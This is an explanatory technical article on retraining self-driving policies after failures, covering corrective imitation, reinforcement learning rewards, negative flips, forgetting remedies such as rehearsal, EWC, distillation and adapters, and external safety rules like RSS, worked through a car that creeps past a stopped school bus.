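Despite its name, TakeVLA involves no human takeovers. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes* (the same main title as Gong's paper), used PDM-Lite as the driver and SimLingo as the policy. PDM-Lite took over for 2.5 seconds when SimLingo failed to slow behind another car, was about to collide or got stuck in traffic. For the second before each takeover there was no expert action to copy. SimLingo produces a short written decision before its path, however, so the researchers trained it to write a warning such as "Stop now to avoid a collision". The loss for one sample is

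L = CE(u, u*) + (1 − m) ℓ(a, a*)

where u is the model's text and u* the corrected text, a is the model's path and a* the expert's, and m is 1 for samples from before the takeover and 0 for all others. CE is cross-entropy, which falls as the model gives the corrected words a higher probability. When m is 1 the second term disappears, and the model learns only from the words.

Three rounds, each with about 50,000 new samples and a step of reinforcement learning, raised the Bench2Drive success rate from 64.8% to 73.7%. In the first round, the expert's driving raised the rate from 64.8% to 68.5%. The warnings and the reinforcement learning added only another 0.3 points, but they increased the safety margin by raising the average time to collision from 7.56 to 8.16 seconds.

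The gains were also uneven. Success at merging rose from 51.9% to 63.6%, while success at giving way stayed at 50%. The reported results are mostly averages over many kinds of failure, but a developer repairing one fault needs to know the failure rate for that fault before and after retraining.

### A car that creeps past a stopped bus

Suppose the developer applies these methods to the rebuilt school bus scene. The car is stationary at second 4, two metres short of the line it must not cross. At second 6 it starts to creep forward, gaining 1 metre per second of speed every second, and it crosses the line at second 8. (The numbers are invented, but the steps follow the published methods.)

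The developer first selects states from before the error. If the car can brake at 3 metres per second squared, it can stop short of the line as long as it starts braking by about second 7.7. Taking ten states per second from second 4.0 to 7.7 gives 38.

| Time | Old policy | Corrected target |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0–5.9 s | stands still, but may already plan to leave | stay still |
| 6.0–7.7 s | creeps forward | brake and stay still |
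| 7.8–8.0 s | can no longer stop short | none; discard these states |

The states from before the car moves are useful because the policy plans several seconds ahead, and its plan at second 5 may already include pulling away. For states from after the car has crossed the line, a person should decide the target, because stopping beside the open door of a bus may be worse than stopping further on.

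At second 7 the car is moving at 1 metre per second. The old policy plans to be 1.5 metres further on after one second and 4 metres further on after two. The corrected path stops after 0.17 metres. If ℓ adds up the absolute differences at those two points, the loss is

|1.5 − 0.17| + |4 − 0.17| = 5.16

and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The developer should also include states from after the stop arm retracts, with targets that move off, or the policy may learn to stay behind the bus indefinitely.

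The old release drove on in 18% of the reruns, so 1,000 varied runs would yield about 180 failures and 6,840 corrective examples. The developer then has to mix these with old data to limit forgetting, the loss of earlier skills during new training. At Zhong and colleagues' ratio of three new examples to one old, the developer would add 2,280 old examples. Gao and colleagues got their best results when only 20% of the training samples were new, which would mean adding 27,360 old examples. In their tests, the driving score fell as the new share rose above 20% and was lowest with no old data.

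The two teams disagree even though both started from versions of SimLingo. They used different corrective data, learning rates and training lengths, any of which could change the best mixture, so the developer would have to try several mixtures. The old examples should include parked coaches and school buses with their stop arms folded away, because a policy that has learned to wait for anything large and yellow would wait for these unnecessarily.

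After training, the developer runs the new policy in the same scenes. It may now wait at second 6 but set off at second 11, when the car behind pulls out and passes. The old policy never reached that state, so the developer needs to label it and train the policy again.

### Reinforcement learning in the failed scene

Reinforcement learning needs a simulator and a reward, but not a corrected path. Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), an early large-scale example, combined imitation with simple rewards to train a policy on more than 100,000 miles of city driving. Imitation alone did well in easy scenarios, but the combination had over 38% fewer failures than imitation alone in the hardest ones. Researchers have since applied the same idea to scenes where a policy has already failed.

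The usual objective is to maximise

J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴴr_H] − λ KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

E is the average over the policy's possible choices, r_t is the reward at step t, and H is the last step. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. KL measures how much the new policy's choices differ from those of a reference policy π_ref, usually the policy from before this stage. λ sets how heavily that difference is penalized.

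In TakeVLA, H is 10 steps covering two seconds, γ is 0.9 and λ is 0.1. The reward at each step is minus the distance from the expert's path, with a further 30 deducted if the car overlaps another road user. The policy proposes eight options for the same scene, and the method compares their total rewards R₁ to R₈:

Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean of all eight) / (standard deviation of all eight)

Training makes options with a positive Aⱼ more likely and options with a negative Aⱼ less likely. If all eight options creep past the bus and score the same, the policy learns nothing from comparing them. Reinforcement learning is therefore better at making an occasional correct choice more common than at producing one the policy never tries. A policy that already waits in most runs is a good candidate for this training.

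Trial and error also takes a lot of computation. Da Col and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with copying an expert's labels, using a policy that reads maps and boxes instead of camera images. Reinforcement learning needed 6.2 million simulated drives to reach 95% of the expert's score, while copying needed 6,800. At the speed they report for camera scenes, 6.2 million nine-second drives would take their eight GPUs roughly a year and a half. The expert itself had trained on 22 million drives, so their method still relies on trial and error, but in a simulator that needs less computation.

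TakeVLA and RefineDrive use fewer resources by scoring one plan at a time from a recorded image, which requires no new camera images. However, the policy doesn't learn to respond to situations created by its first few seconds of driving.

A poorly chosen reward can also make a policy less safe. When Sun and colleagues rewarded their policy with the overall NAVSIM score, its progress score rose from 82.0 to 87.2, but its score for avoiding collisions fell from 98.7 to 98.2 and its time-to-collision score from 95.9 to 94.9. They replaced it with a layered reward:

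R = 2F + (1 − F/2)S + FP/4

F is 1 if the path causes no collision, stays on the road and keeps a safe time to collision, and 0 otherwise. S and P both range from 0 to 1. S measures how large the safety margins are and how late any violation occurs, and P measures progress. An unsafe path scores at most 1 and a safe one at least 2, so progress never compensates for a crash. With this reward, the policy made the same gain in progress, and both safety scores stayed at their earlier levels.

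The layered reward would still fail on the school bus, because F contains nothing about stop arms. A car that waits, with perfect safety margins and no progress, scores 2 + 0.5 + 0 = 2.5. A car that drives past with a margin score of 0.8 and full progress scores 2 + 0.4 + 0.25 = 2.65, so training would encourage driving past. The developer could set F to 0 for any path that passes an extended stop arm, which would cap the score for driving past at 1. This requires the simulator to record at every step whether the arm is out.

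## Why a repair breaks other behaviour, and how developers limit it

Retraining that makes the car wait for the school bus in every rerun of the failed scene may also make it wait behind parked coaches, or merge badly on a road that nobody retested. Developers can limit such side effects in several ways, but most also weaken the repair or delay its release.

### Counting negative flips

A negative flip is a single test case that the old model passed and the new model fails. The idea comes from a paper on image classifiers, *Positive-Congruent Training* by Yan and colleagues (2021). Over N test cases, the negative flip rate is

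NFR = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[old model passes case i and new model fails it]

where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The positive flip rate, PFR, counts the opposite cases, which the old model failed and the new one passes. The overall pass rate changes by PFR − NFR, so it can rise while old cases fail. If the old release passes 900 of 1,000 scenarios and the new one passes 920, the developer may have repaired 20 and broken none, or repaired 70 and broken 50. The pass rate goes from 90% to 92% either way.

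Published driving results contain losses of this kind. In *MindDrive*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a driving model by trial and error on 44 routes in the CARLA simulator. Its successes on those routes rose from 13 to 17, but five routes went from failure to full marks, so at least one earlier success must have turned into a failure. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents R2SE, a method designed to prevent such losses. On the Bench2Drive routes, R2SE raised one driving model's overall success rate from 67.26% to 69.54%, but its success rate at merging fell from 58.75% to 53.33%.

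Researchers use "regression" for different comparisons. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Multi-Trajectory Supervision with Policy Optimization for VLA Driving*, collected 658 NAVSIM scenes in which their starting policy had collided or left the drivable area in all five attempts. They retrained that policy with a standard form of reinforcement learning and, separately, with their own method, then compared the two retrained policies scene by scene.

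| | New method fails | New method passes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method fails | 198 | 93 |
| Standard method passes | 20 | 347 |

Zhang and colleagues count the 93 scenes as repairs and the 20 as regressions, meaning scenes that the standard method fixed and theirs did not. These regressions can't be skills that the starting policy lost, because that policy failed all 658 scenes. If the standard method is treated as the old model, the negative flip rate is 20/658, or 3.0%, but this measures how two repairs differ. The count leaves out the benchmark's more than 11,000 other scenes, where a repair could have broken sound driving.

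The threshold for passing was also low, since any score above zero counted. One "repaired" left turn scored 0.583 because the car no longer crashed or left the road, but it still came too close to a collision.

### Why one correction affects other situations

Shared weights are the basic cause. A training step on the school bus also changes the loss in every other situation. For a small step size η, the loss in another situation B changes by approximately

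Δℓ_B ≈ −η ∇ℓ_bus · ∇ℓ_B

If the two examples push the weights in similar directions, the product of their gradients is positive and training on the bus also improves B. If they push in opposite directions, B gets worse. A school bus with its stop arm out and a parked coach look alike but require different actions, so their gradients may well conflict.

Fu and colleagues found this kind of conflict between two tasks. Their model first chooses a manoeuvre in words, such as "slow down", and then draws a path for it. When both tasks used the same trainable weights, rewards meant to improve the choice of manoeuvre made the paths worse. So they gave each task its own small set of weights and left the path-drawing set unchanged during reinforcement learning.

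The mixture of training data determines whether anything counteracts the damage. Without parked coaches in it, for example, nothing corrects a car that has started waiting behind them. When the loss of earlier skills is severe, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. MindDrive's results after each round of trial and error, on all 220 Bench2Drive routes, look like an example:

| Rounds of further training | Overall success (%) | Overtaking (%) | Traffic signs (%) |
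|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.30 | 66.67 | 56.91 |
| 1 | 48.61 | 64.44 | 54.26 |
| 2 | 55.09 | 75.56 | 57.89 |
| 3 | 53.24 | 64.44 | 61.05 |
| 4 | 46.30 | 53.33 | 54.21 |
| 5 | 45.12 | 48.89 | 55.38 |

After five rounds the model drove worse than before the first. Fu and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, arguing that the policy fitted its recent drives too closely. This is plausible, since those drives covered only 44 routes, but they didn't isolate the cause. They attribute the small dip after the first round to poor reward predictions from a helper network instead. In the third round, the model's traffic-sign score was its best while its overtaking score fell 11 points, which shows the risk of choosing a release by one skill.

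New data can also teach a model to base the right correction on the wrong cue. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, built a test of 269 turns from AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM, three simulators that reconstruct real drives. Openpilot's developers hadn't designed its lane-keeping model for turns at junctions. The researchers raised that model's pass rate on the AlpaSim turns from 19% to 76%, partly with DAgger. Then they tried to correct a remaining weakness, small heading errors inside the junction. They pushed the simulated car off its line, labelled the way back, and drew a quarter of each training batch from these recovery examples.

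The retrained car recovered from 23 of 27 pushes, compared with 14 for a control that had trained equally long without the new examples. But on HUGSIM its pass rate on turns was 17 percentage points lower than the control's (95% interval 6 to 27), which a developer who tested only recovery from pushes would have missed. The car had learned to steer back by following the navigation route, which was accurate in the recovery examples, but Odyssey supplies a coarser route that lies metres off the lane at corners. Of 12 Odyssey turns that the car had driven cleanly before, it now drove 2 cleanly with the coarser route and 11 with an accurate one.

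### Rewards that change driving everywhere

A reward or penalty meant for one situation can make the car more cautious, or more hasty, in others. When Fu and colleagues added a penalty for running red lights to their existing penalty for collisions, success at emergency braking rose from 60.00% to 68.97%, but success at overtaking fell from 71.11% to 57.77%. They attribute the drop to conflicting reward signals. Overall success rose from 50.70% to 51.47%. Adding a penalty for leaving the road or the route brought overtaking back to 73.33%.

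When Liu and colleagues applied R2SE to an older driving model, VAD, in difficult scenarios with aggressive drivers and accidents, the car completed 85% of each route on average, up from 58%. But its score for avoiding infractions fell from 0.769 to 0.477, and its combined driving score also fell. Part of the drop may be because a car that drives further has more chances to break a rule.

Liu and colleagues also reported that reinforcement learning on all of a planner's weights made it overly conservative. The planner's progress score was 0.818 before this training, and its scores afterwards were 0.809 and 0.822, well below R2SE's 0.868. These scores are better evidence that the training failed to improve progress than that it made the planner more conservative.

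A developer can protect progress directly. Zhang and colleagues give no positive credit to a path that makes too little progress compared with a good reference path in the same scene, so the policy can't earn credit just by slowing down to widen its safety margin. For the school bus, the reference path would have to be one where the car waits, or this rule would penalise the repair.

### Randomness and components that depend on each other

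Retraining can change behaviour even when the data stay the same, because the order of the examples and other random choices affect the final weights. Developers control these choices with a number called a seed. Gao and colleagues trained their turning policy from three seeds with the same recipe, and the three versions passed 75.0%, 72.2% and 80.4% of the AlpaSim turns. If a developer had trained the old release from the third seed and the new one from the second, the pass rate would have fallen by about eight points without any deliberate change.

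Randomness in the tests can also cause negative flips, where the old release passes a scenario and the new one fails it. If both releases pass a scenario 95% of the time, a single run of each produces a negative flip with probability 0.95 × 0.05, or nearly 5%. Running the old release twice and comparing the results shows how many flips to expect from chance.

When a system has separate components, changing one can also disrupt another. Suppose a prediction component always reports pedestrians half a second late, and engineers have tuned the planner to brake early to compensate. If a better prediction component removes the delay, the car may brake for people who were never going to cross. Waymo's school bus failures, which followed a new method of prediction, show how serious such a mismatch can be. Gao and colleagues saw the same effect when they replaced the controller that follows the planned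 path on Odyssey. The same policy passed half as many turns, though they tested only one model and one seed.

A correction at one stage of training can also make the next stage less effective. When Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to imitate only human paths, it scored 86.4 on NAVSIM, and reinforcement learning then raised the score to 90.3. Adding extra high-scoring paths to the imitation data raised the score after imitation to 87.2, but reinforcement learning then lowered it to 85.8. Many of the extra paths were far from anything the policy would have driven by itself, and learning them left it with fewer sound options for the next stage to reinforce. When the researchers kept only extra paths close to the policy's own driving, it scored 86.9 after imitation and 91.1 after reinforcement learning. Developers therefore have to judge a correction after the last stage of training.

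### When longer training explains the gain

The recovery examples had taught the car to rely on the route, so Gao and colleagues collected them again with a deliberately unreliable route. In two of three drives, they shifted the route by up to 3 metres and made it jitter, while the labels still led back to the true lane. As intended, the car recovered from 21 of 27 pushes and followed a shifted route no more than the control did. It now kept 6 of the 12 Odyssey turns, up from 2, but still lost the other 6.

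No version trained on the new data had a clear advantage on any of the three benchmarks over a control trained for 12,000 extra steps without that data. On Odyssey, two of the versions, each trained from all three seeds, passed about 8 and 9 percentage points more turns after 12,000 extra steps than the policies they started from. The control, which Gao and colleagues trained from one of those policies, gained 5 points. It also passed 9 points more turns than a control trained for only 6,000 steps.

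They conclude that most of the gain came from training longer. This is the right comparison, but the evidence is weak. The control's 5-point gain has an interval from −2 to +13, and they ran the longer control for only one seed. On that seed, the version they tested most fully gained 4 points over its starting policy, compared with 13 and 12 on the other two. The new data may have helped on those two seeds, but without matching controls nobody can tell.

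Despite these doubts, developers still need a control model trained for just as long without the recovery examples. Comparing the model before and after retraining only measures the combined effect of the new data and the extra training steps. The control takes little compute, since a full final training run took Gao and colleagues about one GPU-hour, whereas collecting the driving data took about 28. It also makes the earlier loss on HUGSIM more credible, because training without the recovery examples did not cause it.

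### Rehearsing old data

The most direct remedy for a shifted mixture is rehearsal, meaning including old examples in the new training. The corrective experiments described earlier did this, but the best mixture differed between them.

A related method keeps the original training task alongside the new one. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the hardest 1% of a planner's training cases, mixed with some ordinary ones. The planner's NAVSIM score rose from 87.0 to 89.7 when training also included imitation of human driving, but only to 87.9 when it didn't. Including imitation raised the progress score from 80.9 to 84.3 and slightly lowered the collision-avoidance score, from 99.0 to 98.7.

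Rehearsal protects only what the old examples contain. If a manoeuvre makes up 0.1% of the old data, a random sample of 2,280 examples will include it about twice, so developers should deliberately include rare but important situations. They also need access to the data. A carmaker that downloads NVIDIA's driving weights can rehearse its own recordings, but not NVIDIA's unreleased training video.

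### Restraining the weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) can work without old examples during retraining. It penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the old behaviour:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σⱼ Fⱼ (θⱼ − θⱼ*)²

L_new is the loss on the new examples, θⱼ* is the old value of weight j, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fⱼ estimates how important the weight was. A developer computes it once, usually from old data, by averaging the squared gradient of the log-probability that the old model gives to its outputs. A weight with a higher F can move less freely. For example, shifting a weight with F = 100 by 0.1 adds the same penalty as shifting one with F = 1 by 1.

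The EWC penalty doesn't distinguish good old behaviour from bad. If the weights that matter most for driving past coaches also make the car drive past school buses, the penalty makes the correction harder. The estimate also treats each weight separately and is accurate only near the old values, so it becomes less reliable as the repair changes the weights more.

Liu and colleagues compared EWC with other methods on NAVSIM's 12,146 test scenes. They measured a forget rate:

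FR = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[Mᵢ < Mᵢ^prev]

Mᵢ is the new score in scene i and Mᵢ^prev the earlier one. Any decline in score counts towards the forget rate, so a plan that became slightly slower raises it without being a negative flip. EWC limited general forgetting and raised the average score to 88.6, but it left the largest share of hard cases unsolved (0.396). Reinforcement learning on all the weights caused severe forgetting. R2SE's forget rate was 41% lower than that of full tuning, and it left the fewest hard cases unsolved. The ranking needs independent confirmation because the paper reporting it also proposes R2SE, but EWC's difficulty with hard cases is what one would expect from its penalty.

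### Distilling from the old model

Developers can also hold the new model to the old one's outputs and let the weights move freely. In this use of distillation, the teacher is the old release and not a larger network. The loss becomes

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + β · average over s of KL(π_old(s) ‖ π_θ(s))

The second term is a KL penalty like the one in reinforcement learning, and β sets its strength. Developers don't need human labels for the old situations, because the old model supplies the targets.

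Fu and colleagues tested such a penalty term in MindDrive. After two rounds of training, the success rate had fallen from 49.30% to 46.73% without the penalty and risen to 55.09% with it. The 55.09% is the highest rate in the table above, so the later decline occurred with the penalty in place. The penalty covers only situations from the training drives and does not directly restrain the policy elsewhere, which may explain part of the decline.

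Distillation on the failed scene would teach the new model to pass the school bus again, so the developer must leave that scene out or give it little weight. Yan and colleagues propose a general version of this for classifiers, giving more weight to examples that the old model got right.

Zhang and colleagues make a similar selection for driving. They look for a path that scores higher than the policy's current plan without lowering its protected safety scores by more than a small tolerance. Then they move the current plan part of the way towards that path and score the result. In one round, 10,351 of 39,261 candidates failed this second check, even though the better path had passed. In scenes with no acceptable improvement, the policy trains only to repeat its current plan. The method allows only small changes, and three rounds raised the average score slightly, from 91.10 to 91.45.

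### Adapters

An adapter is a small set of new weights that developers add to a network while freezing the original ones. In the common low-rank form, it changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + AB/r

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million weights. With rank r = 16, A is 1,000 by 16 and B is 16 by 1,000, so the developer trains only 32,000 weights. Switching the adapter off restores the old policy exactly, which rehearsal, EWC and distillation cannot do.

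The difficulty is deciding when to switch the repair on. R2SE trains several adapters for hard cases and uses the disagreement among them to choose, in each situation, between the adapted and the original planner. This choice raised its NAVSIM score from 89.7 to 91.6. The gain was smaller at the two extreme thresholds that Liu and colleagues tried, which scored 90.1 and 90.3. A wrong choice on the road could bring back the old failure or apply the repair where it doesn't belong.

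Training only a few weights can still cause side effects while those weights are active. Gao and colleagues froze openpilot's vision encoder and trained only 5% of the parameters, but the recovery examples still made turns worse. The drop in R2SE's performance at merging also occurred with adapters. Larger adapters can store more corrections, but they make it easier to overwrite general driving skills. Liu and colleagues found that performance did not improve steadily as adapter rank increased.

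Using a separate adapter for each fault would keep repairs apart at first. After 50 repairs, though, the developer would have 50 adapters and would need to know what happens when two of them apply to the same scene, such as a school bus stopped in road works. Merging them into one set of weights makes the system simpler again but brings back the risk of interference.

### Promoting a checkpoint only if old cases survive

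With any training method, a developer can keep the old release until a new checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, has passed the old cases. Zhang and colleagues use a simple form of this rule. If a round of retraining doesn't improve the score on a development set, they discard it and stop. But an average score can hide negative flips, so developers should also check individual cases before releasing a new checkpoint for a car.

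A rule against any negative flip, where a new release fails a case the old one passed, would be too strict if each case ran only once. Suppose the new release is as good as the old one and passes each of 1,000 old cases 99% of the time. Its chance of passing all of them in one run is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Developers therefore need to run each case repeatedly and allow for chance failures. They can still set a much stricter limit for a few cases, such as a child stepping out from behind a bus.

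If developers try many checkpoints and keep the one that passes the gate, they also gradually select for performance on the kept cases, and passing becomes weaker evidence of how the system drives on other roads. Gao and colleagues disclose a version of this problem. They chose the unreliable-route data after seeing the earlier repair fail on Odyssey, one of the benchmarks on which they then measured the gain. Developers can reduce the problem by testing on a second set of cases that they never use to choose among checkpoints.

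Delaying a repair also carries risk. If a corrected release stops for school buses but hesitates behind parked coaches, holding it back leaves cars on the road that may drive past children. The developer has to weigh the severity of the errors fixed and introduced, as well as their number, and may need to keep cars running the old release away from school buses until the new one is ready.

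## Rules, safety checks and driving restrictions outside the network

While a retrained release is still in testing, a developer can prevent a failure by changing something outside the network. The developer could keep cars off school bus routes at the start and end of the school day, or add a rule that rejects any path past an extended stop arm. The network's weights stay the same, so it may still propose driving past the bus, and the fix works only if the route restriction or the rule prevents the car from doing so.

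For the school bus, the main options would look roughly like this:

| Change | Effect | Time to deploy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving restriction | no trips near schools at certain hours | hours to days | lost trips |
| Map edit | routes avoid known bus stops | hours to days | detours; no help at unknown stops |
| Question to remote assistance | the car waits until a person answers | days, if cars can already ask | staff and delays |
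| Veto rule | rejects paths past an extended stop arm | days to weeks | needless stops |
| Scorer | picks the safest of several paths | weeks | no help if every path is bad |
| Guidance | pushes the path back as the network forms it | weeks | awkward paths if the push is too strong |
| Parallel system | substitutes its own plan to wait | years to build, then days to weeks per change | a second system to run and maintain |

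(The times are rough estimates, because companies publish few figures.)

### Keeping cars away from the failure

A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it may drive itself. Narrowing this domain is usually the fastest repair. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio slowed down for a flooded road and then drove into the water. According to NHTSA, all affected cars had received an interim restriction by that same date. Waymo filed the recall ten days later (The Next Web, 2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes the restriction as combining weather-related limits and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that might flood. Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

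By comparison, Waymo's software fix for how its cars behave around school buses took from 5 to 17 November 2025 to reach the whole fleet, according to NHTSA, not counting the time needed to write and test it.

A restriction doesn't require the network to improve, but it is imprecise. Limits based on the weather, for example, cancel trips on many wet days when no road floods, and they don't help when a water main bursts on a dry day. Restrictions also disrupt service more when the excluded roads are important, as when Waymo suspended freeway driving because of mistakes in construction zones.

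Map edits can be more precise. A developer can close a single underpass to the route planner so that no car plans a trip through it. Adding information to the map for the driving network to use is a weaker measure. Waymo treats its maps as another input, like its sensors, so a network could give too little weight to a newly marked bus stop, just as it could to a school bus's stop arm in the camera image.

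### Asking a person

Remote assistance lets the car stay cautious until someone has looked at the scene. For a school bus, the delay does little harm because the car should be waiting anyway. But the car has to detect that it needs help. If the network classifies the bus as a parked coach with high confidence, the car won't request help. Remote assistants also make mistakes, as when one gave a wrong answer in Austin.

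A developer could make the car send a question to a person about every large stationary vehicle that might be a school bus. If 4,000 cars each sent two questions per school day and each answer took 30 seconds, answering them would take about 67 hours of work a day. If all the questions came within four hours, about 17 people would have to answer continuously. The developer could also let an answer add caution but never remove it, so "No" would not let a car proceed if it had detected an extended stop arm. After a false detection, the car would then stay stopped until the detection cleared.

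### A rule for following distance

Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems to carmakers, developed the best-known set of rules for checking a planned path, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*). The simplest RSS rule gives the minimum distance a car must keep behind the one in front.

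Suppose the front car, travelling at speed v_f, suddenly brakes at rate B until it stops. The rear car, travelling at speed v_r, takes time ρ to respond. In the worst case, it accelerates at rate a during that time, then brakes at rate b, which is lower than B.

1. During the response time, the rear car covers v_r ρ + ½aρ², and its speed rises to v_r + aρ.
2. It then needs (v_r + aρ)²/2b to stop.
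3. The front car needs v_f²/2B to stop.
4. The initial gap must cover the difference between the two cars' distances:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

If the result is negative, the formula sets d to zero. Checking only the final positions is enough because the front car brakes harder. After the two speeds become equal, the front car is slower, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped.

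Take two cars at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 10.25 metres while responding and reaches 21 metres per second. It needs another 55.1 metres to stop, while the front car needs 25. The safe distance is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres, a gap of roughly two seconds. (These values are only illustrative.)

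If the gap falls below d, the rear car must brake at b or harder after its response time, until the gap is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the one in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. The proof doesn't depend on how the network chose its path.

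The safe distance depends on the parameters. If the front car can brake at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the safe distance rises to 45.4 metres, and a car that kept only 40.4 could hit it. Setting B to infinity, which treats every car ahead as already stationary, gives 65.4 metres. In dense traffic, other drivers would keep moving into a gap that size, and the car would have to brake each time to restore it. Raising b from 4 to 6 shortens the distance to 22 metres but requires harsher braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values because they determine what a driver may assume about everyone else.

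Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) has five basic rules: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take right of way that others haven't given, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. None is specific to school buses. A robotaxi in the next lane could drive past an open bus door without breaking the rule against hitting someone from behind, although the visibility rule might slow it down. The developer would still need a separate rule for the stop arm.

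### Scoring and guiding paths

If a car can only brake in response to a bad path, it may stop where a small change of course would have been enough. A scorer instead compares several paths and picks the best.

*DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) applies this to DiffusionDrive, a public planner that starts from noisy versions of typical paths and refines them in two steps. The method creates variants of the planner's preferred path with 5% changes in heading and speed, or sideways shifts of less than a metre. It adds the planner's second and third choices, checks all the paths against a map and the predicted positions of other road users, and selects the safest. Sural and Rajkumar also trained the planner with extra penalties for leaving the road, coming too close to others and moving jerkily, so DriveSafer isn't purely an outside check.

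The number of plans that scored zero on NAVSIM's 12,146 scenes fell from 653 to 340. A plan scores zero if the car collides, leaves the drivable area or goes in a clearly wrong direction. The average progress score rose from 82.2 to 84.4, so the planner didn't become safer by making less progress.

| Plans scoring zero | DiffusionDrive | DriveSafer |
|---|---|---|
| Left the drivable area | 448 | 154 |
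| All others | 205 | 186 |

The second row, calculated by subtraction, shows that nearly all of the improvement came from keeping the car on the road, where the method could use a map. To avoid collisions, it had to predict what other road users would do, and the collision score rose only from 98.2 to 98.3.

Sural and Rajkumar report only the combined effect of the training penalties and the scorer, so a developer can't tell how much the scorer would achieve alone. They say 313 scenes rose from zero to a positive score, which equals the drop in the total number of zero-scoring scenes, from 653 to 340. If they counted scene by scene, no plan newly fell to zero, but if they only subtracted the totals, some may have. The method requires the car's position to within a fraction of a lane, and they have not yet tested it on the road.

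With a planner that refines its path in steps, a developer can intervene before the path is finished. At each step, guidance moves the path x slightly in the direction that lowers a safety cost C:

x ← x − s ∇C(x)

For the school bus, C could grow with how far the path extends past the stopping point. If the strength s is too low, the finished path may still pass the bus, and if it is too high, the path may contain braking or steering that no passenger would accept. Guidance makes a good path more likely but doesn't guarantee one, so a veto afterwards is still useful.

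*Enhance Planning with Physics-informed Safety Controller for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds a comparable penalty for approaching obstacles to the controller that turns the planned path into steering and acceleration. The controller normally follows the path but can depart from it if it leads into an obstacle. The penalty is up to three times as heavy at junctions as on the open road, and a developer can adjust it without retraining. But the obstacle map comes from the same network as the path, so the controller will not steer around a pedestrian that the network misses.

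### What Mobileye, NVIDIA and Waymo use

Mobileye's design has two complete driving systems, a primary and a fallback, and a guardian that checks the primary's plan. If the guardian rejects the plan, the car follows the fallback. Mobileye explains that majority voting works for yes-or-no questions such as whether to brake, but not when three systems produce three different paths. The simplest alternative, braking whenever any one of three sensors signals a need to brake, would triple the probability of unnecessary braking, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"*.

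Suppose the primary, guardian and fallback each fail with probability ε, independently of one another. The car gets a bad plan in three cases:

- the primary is wrong and the guardian approves it: ε²
- the primary is right, but the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong: (1 − ε)ε²
- the primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is wrong too: (1 − ε)ε²

The total probability of a bad plan is 3ε² − 2ε³, the same as for a majority vote among three. If ε is one in 1,000, the car gets a bad plan about three times in a million. Mobileye presents the general result as a theorem that requires the parts to fail independently, which is hard to achieve. If low sun or a gap in shared training data makes all three parts fail together once in 10,000 cases, the failure rate is at least 100 in a million, however well they perform otherwise.

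NVIDIA's arrangement is similar. In a diagram from NVIDIA (2025), safety guardrails pass on either the end-to-end model's validated plan or a fallback plan from a modular stack. TechInformed reports that Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, said an evaluator returns control to "a simpler, safer guardrail system" when confidence is low. Confidence alone would be a poor trigger for the school bus, since a network can be wrong even when its confidence is high. NVIDIA's diagram also lists anomalies as an input to the guardrails, but doesn't show how the system detects them.

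More recently, NVIDIA has described guardrails made of deterministic, rule-based functions, which always give the same result for the same input. Its examples include automatic emergency braking and collision warnings, which would not make a car wait for a school bus if the lane beside the bus were clear. The parallel stack could do so if its own rules covered stop arms. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani says that the parallel stack in the Mercedes-Benz CLA backs up sensing and execution as well as planning. Such a design takes a lot of work. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) quotes Huang as saying that the whole joint effort took several thousand people and at least five years.

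Waymo's validation layer, which the company calls independent, seems to share information with the driver it checks. Waymo says the decoder that generates the car's paths also generates signals for validating them, and that the foundation model's readable objects and road elements support the check. Waymo mentions no separate perception for the layer, so if the foundation model misses a stop arm, the layer may well miss it too. The layer therefore looks better suited to catching bad decisions about things the car has detected than to catching missed detections.

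### When a rule works and when it doesn't

People can read a rule, which is a great advantage. Without running the network, a developer can test the stop-arm rule on thousands of invented paths and confirm that it rejects the right ones. Outsiders can check rules too. An engineer at a parts supplier found a small error in the original derivation of the RSS distance, and Braun (2018) published a corrected version in *Minimum safe distance*. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified the rule for following another vehicle. Nobody can check a network's weights in this way. A rule also stays in force after the network is retrained, whereas Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that developers have to collect evidence from miles driven again once the planning software changes.

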